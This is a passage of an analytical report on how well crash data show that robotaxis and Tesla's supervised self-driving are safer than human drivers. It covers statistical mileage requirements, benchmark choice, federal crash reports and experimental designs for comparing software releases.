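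Two other recent crashes caused critical or life-threatening injuries. In Los Angeles in July, according to Waymo, a car struck a pedestrian, swerved into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo vehicle (ABC7 San Francisco, *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California*, 2026). In Phoenix on November 16, a fast-moving car hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo's latest published data predate both crashes.

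According to these accounts, other drivers started all five crashes, though many of the details come from Waymo. It would still be unfair to drop the three deaths from Waymo's record while keeping every death in the human one, because human drivers are also involved in fatal crashes that others started. A fair comparison would count only the crashes each side started. Waymo would then have no deaths in 271.3 million miles, but that only rules out a rate above about 1.1 per 100 million miles, roughly the human average.

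If every death counts, each one increases the distance needed to show a rate no worse than 1.09:

| Deaths so far | Miles needed for 95% confidence |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 435 million |
| 2 | 578 million |
| 3 | 711 million |

Waymo had two deaths by the end of June, at less than half the required mileage. At the national rate, about three deaths would be expected over the distance it had driven, and a fleet with that death rate would have two or fewer about 43% of the time. Waymo's count is therefore compatible with a large improvement or with none.

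Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a limit. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and be involved in about 96 deaths, to estimate its rate to within 20%. A test with an 80% chance of detecting that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers would require about 11 billion miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to detect. A fleet that was 80% safer would have about an 87% chance of passing the test in the table, with no more than two deaths in 578 million miles.

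### Why the national rate is a poor benchmark

The 1.09 figure covers every kind of road and vehicle, including motorcycles, whose death rate is about 20 times the average. Waymo's published comparison covers only passenger cars on surface streets. Those streets usually have lower speeds than rural highways but more pedestrians and junctions, so a fair benchmark for them could be higher or lower than the national rate. A fleet would need to drive 600 million miles without a death to show that it beats a benchmark of 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, or 150 million miles if the benchmark were 2.

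Crash rates also differ between cities. In Waymo's benchmarks, human-driven cars in San Francisco are in crashes with a serious injury or death about four times as often per mile as those in Phoenix, so the company advises against using a national average.

A fair benchmark would count the vehicles involved, as with ordinary crash rates. The national rate counts the San Francisco death once, although six vehicles were hit. A human rate for vehicles in fatal crashes would therefore be higher than 1.09. Waymo has published benchmarks for fatal crashes but says it hasn't driven far enough to use them.

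### What serious injuries suggest about deaths

Waymo can already test the broader category of crashes in which police recorded that someone inside or outside the Waymo was killed or had an incapacitating injury. Its cars had about 3 of these severe crashes through June, compared with 58 expected at the human benchmark. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the true reduction is probably between 85% and 99%.

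Severe crashes make up under 2% of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with nearly 6% in the human-driver benchmark, so Waymo's injury crashes appear to be milder. This makes it less likely that Waymo prevents minor injuries but not fatal ones.

Waymo's rates by city imply one severe crash in Phoenix and two in San Francisco. The Tempe and San Francisco deaths are therefore probably two of the three. How much that says about deaths depends on how many of the 58 expected crashes would have been fatal:

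| Share of severe human crashes that are fatal | Fatal crashes expected | Chance that a fleet no safer would have two or fewer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 2.9 | 45% |
| 10% | 5.8 | 7% |
| 20% | 11.6 | 0.07% |

If the share is 20%, Waymo's record is already strong evidence of fewer deaths. If it is 5%, the record provides almost no evidence about deaths, even though the reduction in severe crashes is beyond reasonable doubt.

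Waymo's severe-crash record has improved as its cars have driven more miles. Through December 2025, Waymo reported 35 fewer severe crashes than expected, a 92% reduction, which implies about 3 crashes where 38 were expected. Six months later, the expected number had risen by 20, but Waymo's count was still about 3. Delayed data may explain part of this improvement, because Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks the severity as "unknown" if it can't get the report in time. But about 26 severe crashes would have to be missing for the true reduction to be only 50%, which is hard to believe because the company has to report every alleged injury.

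### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

Simulation lets researchers study fatal crashes without waiting for automated vehicles to be involved in them. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. If a fleet were in each role equally often, these results imply that it would avoid 91% of fatal crashes, close to the reduction in severe crashes seen on the road.

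The agreement is encouraging, but the study has a built-in bias because it includes only crashes that human drivers had. It can show deaths the software would prevent, but not new ones it would cause. Replaying ordinary human crashes would not have revealed that the Cruise car would pull over with a pedestrian underneath it. The results also come from one city and from the company that makes the software.

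Replays also depend on assumptions about what would have happened next. If the software brakes earlier than the human driver did, the simulator has to estimate how the other driver would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad (2026) note in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that such simulations depend on their models and may not be definitive.

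### Adding evidence from before the driving

Lorenzo Strigini, who studies software reliability at City St George's, University of London, points out that the 275-million-mile argument uses only distance as evidence of safety. It also assumes that the car and the way people use it stay the same. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes his comments from a mailing list.

Evidence gathered before deployment can reduce the driving distance needed. Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections*, estimate accident rates by combining how often hazards occur with how often a car fails to handle them. In their simulation, a car moves between intersections and open road, at high or low speed, and sometimes meets a hazard that requires braking. It may detect the hazard in time, detect it late or miss it. The frequency of hazards comes from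 recordings of human driving, and the chance of missing one comes from tests of the perception system.

The answer's reliability depends on the model. Popov and colleagues consider only collisions between four-wheeled vehicles and assume that those below 15 metres per second (about 34 mph) cause no serious injuries. The model therefore excludes the Tempe death, in which a motorcycle hit a car travelling at 8 mph.

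Bayesian methods combine this kind of evidence with the driving record. An assessor starts with a prior, which gives a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as the miles accumulate. An optimistic prior can produce an optimistic answer, so Salako and Muhammad use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor commits to only a few statements, and the method finds the least favourable prior consistent with them.

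Suppose an assessor is 90% confident before deployment that a fleet's death rate is no more than a tenth of the human rate, or 0.109 per 100 million miles. The goal is 95% confidence that it is no more than 1.09. The least favourable prior puts the 90% on a rate of exactly 0.109 and the other 10% on a rate just above 1.09. After n hundred million miles without a death,

confidence = 0.9e^(−0.109n) ÷ (0.9e^(−0.109n) + 0.1e^(−1.09n)).

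An assessor who is already 90% confident from tests and simulations would reach 95% after the fleet had driven about 76 million miles, instead of 275 million. An assessor who started at 50% would need 300 million. The shorter distance is therefore enough only if the tests and simulations justify starting at 90%.

A failure can undo this confidence. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that either allows the car's planned path or intervenes. It can fail by intervening needlessly or by missing a danger. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, then in the worst case a single miss proves that this monitor isn't good, and no number of later successes restores any confidence.

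If the assessor can justify a small minimum probability for each kind of failure, recovery is possible but slow. In one case, after a failure that followed about 900 billion correct decisions, the monitor needed about 10 trillion more correct decisions. Ignoring the kind of failure made this requirement look about a thousand times smaller. Counts of fatal crashes can mislead similarly if they don't distinguish a motorcycle hitting a slowing robotaxi from a robotaxi failing to detect a pedestrian.

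Salako and Muhammad also tested the assumption that each decision is independent of the last. When they allowed for some doubt about this, confidence in the system at first rose as more decisions passed without a failure, but eventually fell. A very long run without failures may mean only that the system has stayed in easy conditions, and in the worst case that becomes the most likely explanation.

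### Why the bounds expire with an update

Salako and Muhammad warn that their results apply only between significant software updates or changes in driving conditions. They model every decision as a draw from the same process, with a fixed chance of each kind of failure. Retraining the software or changing the threshold at which it intervenes can alter those chances, and earlier successes are then no longer reliable evidence about the current system.

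This is a serious limit for a fleet that learns through releases. In the four areas that Waymo's December and June figures both cover, its cars drove about 92 million miles in six months, or 3.5 million a week. At that pace, a single release would have to run for about 18 months without a death to reach 275 million miles, and for about five months to reach the 76 million in the example. Waymo replaced the release that had the school-bus fault after about two months.

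Other researchers have extended these methods so that evidence about the old version of a system can count towards an updated one, provided the assessor can justify some confidence that the update is no worse. That confidence has to come from testing, and Waymo did not find the school-bus fault in its testing.

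## Do the results carry over to other companies and to supervised systems?

The strongest evidence on driverless safety concerns Waymo alone, partly because of the company's scale. In October 2026 its cars were driving about seven times as many miles a week as Tesla's robotaxis (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*). Other companies also don't publish the city-by-city mileage needed for a fair benchmark, and no federal rule requires them to.

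### Two driverless fleets in one city

Chen and Shladover's *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* is the most direct test of whether results for one driverless system apply to another. It compares crashes per million miles on San Francisco's surface streets for Uber drivers, automated test cars with a safety driver, and the driverless cars of Waymo and Cruise. The test cars crashed about as often as the Uber drivers, while Waymo's driverless cars crashed less often and Cruise's crashed more often.

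Waymo and Cruise faced the same hills, pedestrians and weather, so the difference between them probably isn't due to the city. They also had the same duty to report minor contacts, so comparing them is fairer than comparing either with Uber. Chen and Shladover cautioned that the samples were too small to settle whether either system was safer than a human driver. Cruise has since closed, so it won't produce a larger sample. Still, the study doesn't support applying Waymo's crash rate to another company's cars.

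### Zoox, Apollo Go and driverless trucks

Zoox carries passengers in a purpose-built vehicle without a steering wheel. Its fleet is small; a recall in December 2025 covered 332 vehicles. Human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 crashes per million miles. Zoox had ten reportable crashes, so its record is better than the human rate only if its vehicles drove more than about 2.5 million miles. Cruise had 50, so its vehicles would need to have driven more than about 12 million. Both counts may include supervised testing.

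Baidu's Apollo Go, a Chinese robotaxi service, comes closest to Waymo in scale. In November 2025 Baidu said its cars had driven more than 140 million kilometres (about 87 million miles) without a driver. That would be enough to measure an injury rate well, but Baidu has not published a list of individual crashes or a human benchmark for the same streets, so outsiders can't calculate how safe the cars are.

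Driverless trucks have driven far fewer miles. Aurora began hauling freight without a driver between Dallas and Houston in 2025, and by early 2026 it reported about 250,000 driverless miles with no collision attributable to its system. Having no such collisions over that distance rules out only rates above about 12 crashes per million miles, roughly three times the human rate in the IIHS study. Aurora's count also excludes crashes that other drivers caused, which Waymo's count includes.

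### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla started its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with about a dozen cars and human safety monitors on board. The company's federal reports list 14 crashes in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg (2026). By May 2026 the Austin fleet had grown to only about 50 cars, some still with a monitor in the front seat, according to Reuters (2026).

In July, Tesla's AI chief said the fleet had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). This would be weak evidence of safety even if "notable" covered every injury crash. At Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, human drivers would average about 1.4 injury crashes over that distance and would have none about 24% of the time.

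On September 3, 2026, Tesla put its Cybercab into service in Austin. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an audit of how Tesla had certified that the car meets federal safety standards. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers the first two months of service.

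Eight crashes could be many or few, depending on the mileage and on what happened in them. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a federal report of a Dallas crash categorized as "minor with hospitalization". The robotaxi had driven over a pothole at about 29 mph, and a passenger said they sought medical care. In another reported Tesla collision, a remote operator was driving, according to Walford (2026) in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, so the software may not have been at fault.

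### Tesla's claim for supervised driving

Most of Tesla's automated miles come from a different product, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. It steers, brakes and follows a route on most kinds of road, but it is a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise.

In mid-2026, Tesla reported on its safety page that cars using FSD travelled 5.3 million miles per major collision, about eight times the 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. By November, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions, according to the investor newsletter *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026).

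The two sides of this ratio cover different crashes. For its own cars, Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag deployed. For the US average, Tesla divides national mileage by the number of vehicles in crashes where at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides. This reduced an earlier Tesla claim, which also included its older Autopilot system, from ten times to about three.

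Tesla's figures for its own cars allow a better comparison. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) relays most of them:

| Group | Miles per major collision | Ratio to the row above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All US vehicles | 660,000 | |
| Teslas driven manually, without active safety features | 855,000 | 1.3 |
| Teslas driven manually, with active safety features | 2.2 million | 2.6 |
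| Teslas using FSD | 5.3 million | 2.4 |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and blind-spot monitoring. The three ratios multiply to eight, but only the last one, 2.4, compares FSD with the same brand's modern cars driven manually. Much of the advertised advantage therefore exists before the driver switches FSD on.

If Benedetti's correction is right, the average US vehicle goes about 2 million miles between airbag crashes, three times as far as Tesla's figure implies and more than twice as far as a Tesla without active safety features. Those older Teslas may be unusually prone to crashes, or the federal sample and Tesla's sensor data may still cover different events.

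### Where drivers switch it on

Even the ratio of 2.4 is partly due to where people use FSD. In 2025, 63% of FSD miles in North America were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles in Teslas with active safety features. Suppose that every car has one major collision per 4 million miles on highways and one per million elsewhere, whether FSD or a person is driving. FSD would then have 19% fewer major collisions per mile, only because a larger share of its miles are on highways.

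Tesla's *Article 39*, the company's evidence for approval in Europe, removes this effect by comparing cars on the same class of road. Major collisions were less frequent with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features, by 69% on main through roads, 50% on busy urban roads and 40% on local streets. Differences this large, over nearly 2 billion miles of driving with FSD, are unlikely to be due to chance.

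Selection could still explain the difference between the FSD and manual figures. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison does not control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the manoeuvre. If drivers take over in rain or at roadworks, the hardest miles are counted as manual driving. The FSD figures also cover only cars with one recent generation of hardware, while the manual group appears to include a wider range.

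Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or within the previous five seconds, whereas the Standing General Order uses a 30-second window. If a driver takes over to escape a bad manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla counts the crash as manual. Such cases are probably a small share of the total, but each one makes FSD look safer in the comparison because it lowers the FSD count and raises the manual count.

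Senator Markey's office (2026) also warned in a letter to NHTSA that a crash that destroys a car's communications may send Tesla no data. That could hide some of the worst crashes, though it would affect manual driving too. Koopman argues in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that Tesla's report is marketing rather than serious safety analysis. That criticism is fair for the eightfold claim, but the comparison by road class deserves more weight.

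None of these figures can show how FSD would perform without a driver. If software made a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver caught 99.9% of these mistakes, the car would crash once every 10 million miles. Without the driver, it would crash every 10,000 miles. If the driver paid less attention and caught only 99.5%, the car would crash five times as often with the same software.

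### What federal reports and investigations show

Palit, Kumarasamy and Osman (2025), in *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4*, found that Tesla filed more crash reports than any other company between 2021 and July 2024. This is weak evidence of risk, because Tesla has a very large fleet and its cars can report many crashes automatically.

Reported crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance have kept rising. They reached a monthly record of 236 in July 2026, four of them fatal, according to *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026). Later filings included three more fatal crashes, according to *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026).

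Use of FSD has grown quickly too. Early in 2026, owners were driving more than 20 million miles a day with it. At Tesla's claimed rate, that implies about 117 major collisions a month. The federal count is twice as high, but it also includes Autopilot, crashes up to 30 seconds after the system switched off, and collisions with pedestrians that set off no airbag. Both figures could be right, but outsiders can't reconcile them because Tesla routinely redacts the details of its crashes. According to the senators' letter, it is the only company that does so.

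NHTSA's investigations show more about how the system fails. FSD senses the road only with cameras. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of which killed a pedestrian, in conditions such as sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software either failed to detect that its cameras' view was impaired or warned the driver only just before impact. NHTSA found further crashes in Tesla's responses, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

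The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla began work on a fix on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the crash to the regulator. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA found that gaps in Tesla's internal data could have led the company to under-report such crashes. In March 2026 the agency moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can precede a recall, and Electrek reported that the agency was examining six more incidents.

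NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened a separate investigation covering about 2.9 million vehicles, after reports of cars running red lights and driving into opposing lanes. The agency had linked 58 incidents to FSD, according to Electrek (2026). In January 2026 Tesla still had 8,313 records to check by hand, as NHTSA noted when it extended the deadline. Many will be irrelevant because they came from a keyword search.

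Nine crashes and 58 incidents are few for a system that drives billions of miles, and they don't refute Tesla's collision rates. But they are evidence against removing the driver. In glare, FSD failed to alert the driver when it most needed a human to take over.

### Level 2 systems and automatic emergency braking

Independent research on other brands is less favourable to Level 2 than Tesla's data. In 2024 IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, studied BMW and Nissan cars, some of which had partial automation on top of ordinary crash-avoidance features. They found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevented additional crashes. Those systems did less than FSD does now, so the result may not apply to FSD.

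One plausible reason is that drivers find supervision harder the longer they use a system. IIHS warns that monotonous monitoring tires drivers' attention and that many drivers trust the technology too much. In an earlier experiment by IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, volunteers drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for a month. By the end, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel. The experiment was small, but it followed the same people over time, so differences between cautious and careless drivers can't explain the change.

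Tesla argues that its drivers stay alert, since only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD came within seven seconds of a warning from the system that monitors the driver. But a driver can face the road, trigger no warning and still be thinking about something else.

Automatic emergency braking avoids this problem because nobody has to supervise it. The driver does all the driving, and the system brakes when a collision is imminent. Its benefit is well established. A research partnership between carmakers and NHTSA, with data on about 98 million vehicles, found that it cut front-to-rear crashes by 46% in models from 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in models from 2021 to 2023. The pedestrian version was much less effective, with a reduction of about 9%.

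Level 2 can improve on this only if it prevents more crashes than drivers' wandering attention causes. Tesla's data suggest that FSD may do this, but the BMW and Nissan studies found no sign of it. A convincing test would turn the feature on for randomly chosen drivers and count every crash in their cars, whether or not the system was engaged at the time.

### New cities

Waymo's record has carried over well between the warm cities where it publishes results. Its injury-crash rates in Austin and Atlanta are in the same narrow range as in its older markets. Waymo has driven 21 million miles in Austin, far more than the 0.6 million that IIHS's inconclusive result there was based on, but Austin and Atlanta together account for 11% of its driverless miles. Waymo was operating in 11 metropolitan areas by May 2026, more than twice as many as its published results cover, and it planned to launch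 in 20 new cities that year, according to Fortune (2026).

Jang's insurance model shows that data from a few cities are weak evidence about the claim rate in a new one. Under a standard starting assumption about how much risk varies between cities, the predicted rate for a new city ranged over several orders of magnitude. Jang had to assume less variation to get a usable forecast.

The model then draws more on data from places that resemble the new city. It divides cities into hexagons about 460 metres across and compares the hexagons' roads, population, land use and crash history. Downtown Phoenix may have more in common with downtown Austin than with its own suburbs. The approach is sensible, but Jang estimates that its advantage over simpler methods would be detectable only with about twelve cities.

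Tesla says its software can work almost anywhere without detailed local maps. Former employees told Reuters that staff spent months filming and labelling the Austin service area before the launch, and that the company doubled its labelling team in Utah to about 300. If this is true, the Austin results depend partly on preparation that Tesla would have to repeat in each new city.

### Freeways, snow and other countries

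No published comparison covers driverless cars on freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways in November 2026. Much of Waymo's advantage comes from having fewer intersection crashes, which hardly occur on freeways because there is no crossing traffic. Mistakes are also more dangerous at freeway speeds, because a car at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25 mph. FSD has driven more than a billion highway miles, but always with a driver watching.

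Snow hides lane markings, can cover sensors and lengthens stopping distances. A car braking from 25 mph might stop in about 9 metres on a dry road but need about 31 metres on packed snow. Human drivers also crash more in snow, so a robotaxi's advantage over them could shrink or grow. The crashes in glare and fog are a reason to expect camera-only systems to have trouble in snow, though Waymo's lidar and radar also work less well when it is heavy.

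Outside the United States, the most detailed recent figures concern supervised driving. EVWire (2026) reported that about 70,000 people in five European countries were using Tesla's FSD by August 2026. It also reported that Tesla recorded no highway collisions in 26 million miles with FSD between April 10 and July 26, compared with 88 in 266.8 million miles for manually driven Teslas with active safety features. At the manual rate, FSD would have had between eight and nine collisions. Chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 5,000 times, but drivers chose when to use the system.

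A robotaxi abroad would also be compared with different human drivers. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles is 82% below its US human benchmark. If drivers in another country had half as many injury crashes per mile as that benchmark, the same Waymo rate would be 64% below theirs.

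## Can the safety gain be credited to self-adjusting control?

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes is the difference between a whole service, including its cars, sensors, maps, staff and operating rules, and ordinary human driving. Waymo describes its research question as "what is the effect of Waymo's driving on the status quo". The answer is useful to a city deciding whether to admit robotaxis, but it doesn't show which part of the service prevents the crashes. A fleet with the same sensors and rules but much simpler software might do nearly as well, or far worse.

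The credit self-adjustment deserves also depends on the kind of adjustment. A car that didn't react to its surroundings would crash almost at once, so measuring the benefit of reacting is much the same as asking whether the car can drive. Waymo's cars almost certainly don't learn during a trip. The remaining question is whether fleet learning, through years of retraining and new releases, has made the cars safer than they would have been with their original software.

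### Other reasons a robotaxi might crash less

Better sensors can prevent crashes whatever software interprets their data. Lidar works in the dark, and a robotaxi's sensors cover every direction at once, so they can detect a cyclist on the right when a human driver would be watching oncoming traffic. Detailed maps also help, because they give the software the position of a stop sign even when a branch hides it. Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026).

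Obeying the speed limit is a simple rule with a large effect. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car doing 35 mph needs nearly twice the distance of one doing 25. At the point where the slower car would have stopped, the faster one is still moving at about 24 mph. A robotaxi is also never drunk, tired or on the phone, and that would remain true even if the company never updated its software again.

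Waymo requires all its passengers to wear seat belts. Belts prevent injuries rather than crashes, so they can't explain the 82% drop in crashes that set off an airbag.

Road choice is harder to rule out as an explanation. Waymo's benchmark gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, but each area is a little over a square kilometre. If the cars avoid an awkward junction by going one block further, the benchmark still includes human drivers' crashes at that junction.

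Maintenance may also help, since a company can service its whole fleet on schedule, while some private cars have worn tyres or weak brakes. Swiss Re's data suggest that newer human-driven cars have about 20% fewer injury claims than average. That difference probably includes some of the effect of less worn parts, so the condition of the cars is unlikely to explain most of Waymo's advantage.

Waymo estimates that it has prevented 841 injury crashes, 389 of them at intersections. Sobriety and obeying speed limits are a less convincing explanation for the reduction at intersections. Avoiding other drivers' mistakes there takes both sensors and software, and crash counts can't show how much each contributes.

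Cruise's record suggests that the advantages common to all robotaxis are not enough to reduce crashes. Its driverless cars also had lidar and detailed maps, and they eliminated the risk of a drunk driver, yet they crashed more often than Uber drivers in a small San Francisco study. Waymo's cars did better, possibly because of the software, the sensors or the way the company ran its service. Both companies updated their software, so the comparison doesn't test the effect of fleet learning.

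### The people who help from a distance

Remote assistance could prevent crashes by letting a car stop and request help when it can't interpret a scene. Waymo says this is partly why it has been able to expand safely, and that an independent audit found the programme follows industry best practices. But an audit of procedures doesn't measure how many crashes the staff prevent. Staff can also introduce errors. In Austin, an agent wrongly told a car that a school bus had no active signals.

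Federal crash reports do not separate the human contribution from the software's. NHTSA's *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* (2025) defines the options for a field on who was responsible for the driving. "Remote" covers anyone outside the car who can drive it, take over or assist, and "None" means no person was responsible for any part of the driving task. A company whose remote staff only give advice could plausibly choose either.

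Waymo files its driverless crashes under "None", while Cruise used "Remote". *Where ADS Crashes Differ* found that 455 of the 456 crashes filed under "None" from 2021 to 2024 were Waymo's. The field therefore mostly reflects each company's filing practice. It doesn't record whether anyone advised the car before the crash, and crash reports omit cases where good advice prevented one.

To estimate the benefit, researchers would need a log of every request for help and the answer the car received. They would also have to simulate what the car would have done without that answer.

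### What pooling hides

Waymo pools crash data across its software releases to have enough crashes for a reliable comparison, and notes that studies of automatic emergency braking also pool systems from several manufacturers. This is a reasonable defence of pooling for measuring the whole service. But the braking studies can compare cars with and without the feature, while Waymo has no fleet that went without retraining to use as a comparison.

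Subtracting one cumulative total from the next gives a rough view of a single quarter. The table does this with the figures that Waymo published for the period through March 2026 and those it later published through June:

| | Through March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles | 220.6 million | 50.7 million |
| Waymo injury crashes | 156 | 27 |
| Waymo crashes per million miles | 0.71 | 0.53 |
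| Human benchmark per million miles | 3.91 | 3.18 |
| Reduction | 82% | 83% |

Waymo's injury rate was about 25% lower in the spring quarter, but this is weak evidence that its software improved. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The human benchmark for the added miles was also 19% lower, so Waymo's advantage over human drivers barely changed. The benchmark may have fallen because Waymo's cars moved to calmer streets. Waymo may also have revised its data on human drivers for earlier miles, in which case the real fall was smaller than 19%.

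The same subtraction doesn't work for the first quarter of 2026, because the March totals included Atlanta for the first time (Waymo, 2026) and so added miles from earlier periods.

### Version labels in crash reports

Federal crash reports now include some information about software versions. Jang found three labels in the reports on Waymo's 648 crashes from June 2025 through April 2026: fifth generation version 9, fifth generation version 10 and sixth generation version 10. The generation refers to the car's hardware, so comparing the fifth and sixth would mix the effects of new sensors and new software.

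The version numbers also don't distinguish every release. Waymo's fleet ran at least three releases in that period: one before the school-bus fault, one with it and one meant to fix it. Only two version numbers appear, so at least one must cover more than one release.

Before June 2025, the reporting form had separate fields for the system, hardware and software versions. Under the current order, companies report an "automation feature version" and can ask NHTSA to keep it confidential. NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026), a request to renew the reporting programme, gives over-the-air updates as one reason the agency needs monthly rather than quarterly reports of less serious crashes.

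The main gap in the data is mileage by version, which is needed to turn the version labels into crash rates. Waymo publishes its mileage by city, so Jang had no separate figure for each version to use in his insurance model. The model's estimates imply that fifth-generation version 10 crashes about 14 times as often as version 9 on the same hardware. The likely explanation is that version 10 drove most of the miles.

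### How far two releases would have to drive

Even with mileage for every release, a modest improvement would be hard to detect. Suppose one release has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the next has 0.536, or 20% fewer. A conventional test is designed to have a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (80% power).

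To meet both targets, the expected gap between the two crash counts has to be 2.8 times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. That multiple is the sum of 1.96 for the 5% level and 0.84 for the 80% power. The variance of a crash count is about equal to the count itself, so if each release drives m million miles,

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.67 + 0.536) ÷ (0.67 − 0.536)² ≈ 530.

Over 530 million miles, the old release would have about 355 injury crashes and the new one about 284. At its spring 2026 pace of roughly 50 million miles a quarter, Waymo would need more than five years to drive that far on both. Larger differences take much less driving to detect:

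| New release's injury crashes, compared with 0.67 | Miles needed on each release | Time to drive both distances |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% fewer | 2.2 billion | 22 years |
| 20% fewer | 530 million | 5 years |
| 50% fewer | 70 million | 8 months |
| Twice as many | 35 million | 4 months |

The release with the school-bus fault was in service for about two months. At its spring pace, the fleet would have driven about 34 million miles in that time, barely enough to detect a doubling of the injury rate.

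A bigger fleet could cover both 530-million-mile distances sooner. It would take about ten months if Waymo reaches its reported goal of 20,000 cars and each drives as far as its cars do now. But the company would have to leave both releases unchanged for that long, even if it found faults in them.

### Designs that could separate the causes

The cleanest design is to randomly assign cars in the same cities to the old or new release each day. Weather, streets, maps and remote staff would then be similar for both groups, so a lasting difference in safety would probably come from the release. A company could also switch whole cities at randomly chosen dates and compare them with cities still waiting. Waymo already introduces releases gradually, but if the first cars to get an update work in quieter districts, the update will look safer than it is.

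Randomization doesn't reduce the number of miles needed. Traffic researchers can measure a controller's effect on fuel use fairly quickly by switching it on and off, but injury crashes are too rare to measure an effect on them as quickly. A release may also combine a retrained model with new rules and other changes, so the experiment would measure their combined effect unless the company changed one part at a time.

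To measure fleet learning, a company could keep some cars on an old release while the rest received every update. Six successive updates that each cut the injury rate by 10% would together cut it by 47%. Detecting a gap that large would take about 80 million miles in each group, compared with 2.2 billion to detect any one of the six steps. But some passengers would be riding with software that the company believed was worse, and regulators would be right to refuse the test if the old release had a known dangerous fault.

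Simulation avoids that risk and lets engineers run both releases on the same recorded scenes. Suppose the releases give different results in 60 of 10,000 scenes, and the new one does better in 40 of those 60. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. A few thousand scenes can therefore reveal a difference that would take years to show up in injury data.

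As with the replays of fatal crashes, the weakness is that the simulator can only estimate how other drivers would react when the new software does something different. Salako and Muhammad similarly argue that if a safety monitor brakes and nothing bad happens, that doesn't prove the braking was necessary, because nobody saw what would have happened without it. Recorded scenes also come from places where earlier software took the car, so they may leave out situations a new release would get into.

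Engineers can also remove one component at a time in simulation, for example by switching off the lidar or replacing a learned predictor with a simple rule. This tests the control architecture more directly, but engineers can't always use the results to divide credit fairly among the components. Suppose cameras and lidar would each miss one pedestrian in 100 on their own, and their errors are independent. Together they miss 100 pedestrians in a million. Removing either sensor raises that to 10,000, but removing both raises it to a million, which is far more than the two separate increases combined.

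Software trained with lidar may also fail without it in ways that software designed for cameras would not. A fair test would require retraining the system each time a component is removed.

In another kind of simulation, Waymo has compared its software with a model of an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict develop. If the software avoids more crashes than the modeled driver, sobriety and attention can't fully explain the safety gain. But the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the software from that of the sensors.

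Counting near-crashes can provide more data from real roads. They are often measured by time to collision, which is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which it is closing. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds. If near-crashes happened 100 times per million miles, each release would need only about 3.5 million miles to reveal a 20% difference, or roughly a week of Waymo's driving.

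But fewer near-crashes don't necessarily mean fewer injuries. A better release might brake hard more often because it detects hazards that the old one missed. A release that failed to detect a pedestrian might not brake at all, so a count of hard braking would miss the most dangerous error. The school-bus violations caused no known collisions, so a crash count would leave them out, and a measure based on short gaps between vehicles might have missed them too.

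Minor crashes have a similar problem. Waymo's cars had about 5.6 reported crashes of any kind per million miles in Jang's data, so detecting a 20% change in that rate would take only about 63 million miles per release. But many of those crashes are bumps at under 1 mph, and a release could reduce them without preventing any injuries.

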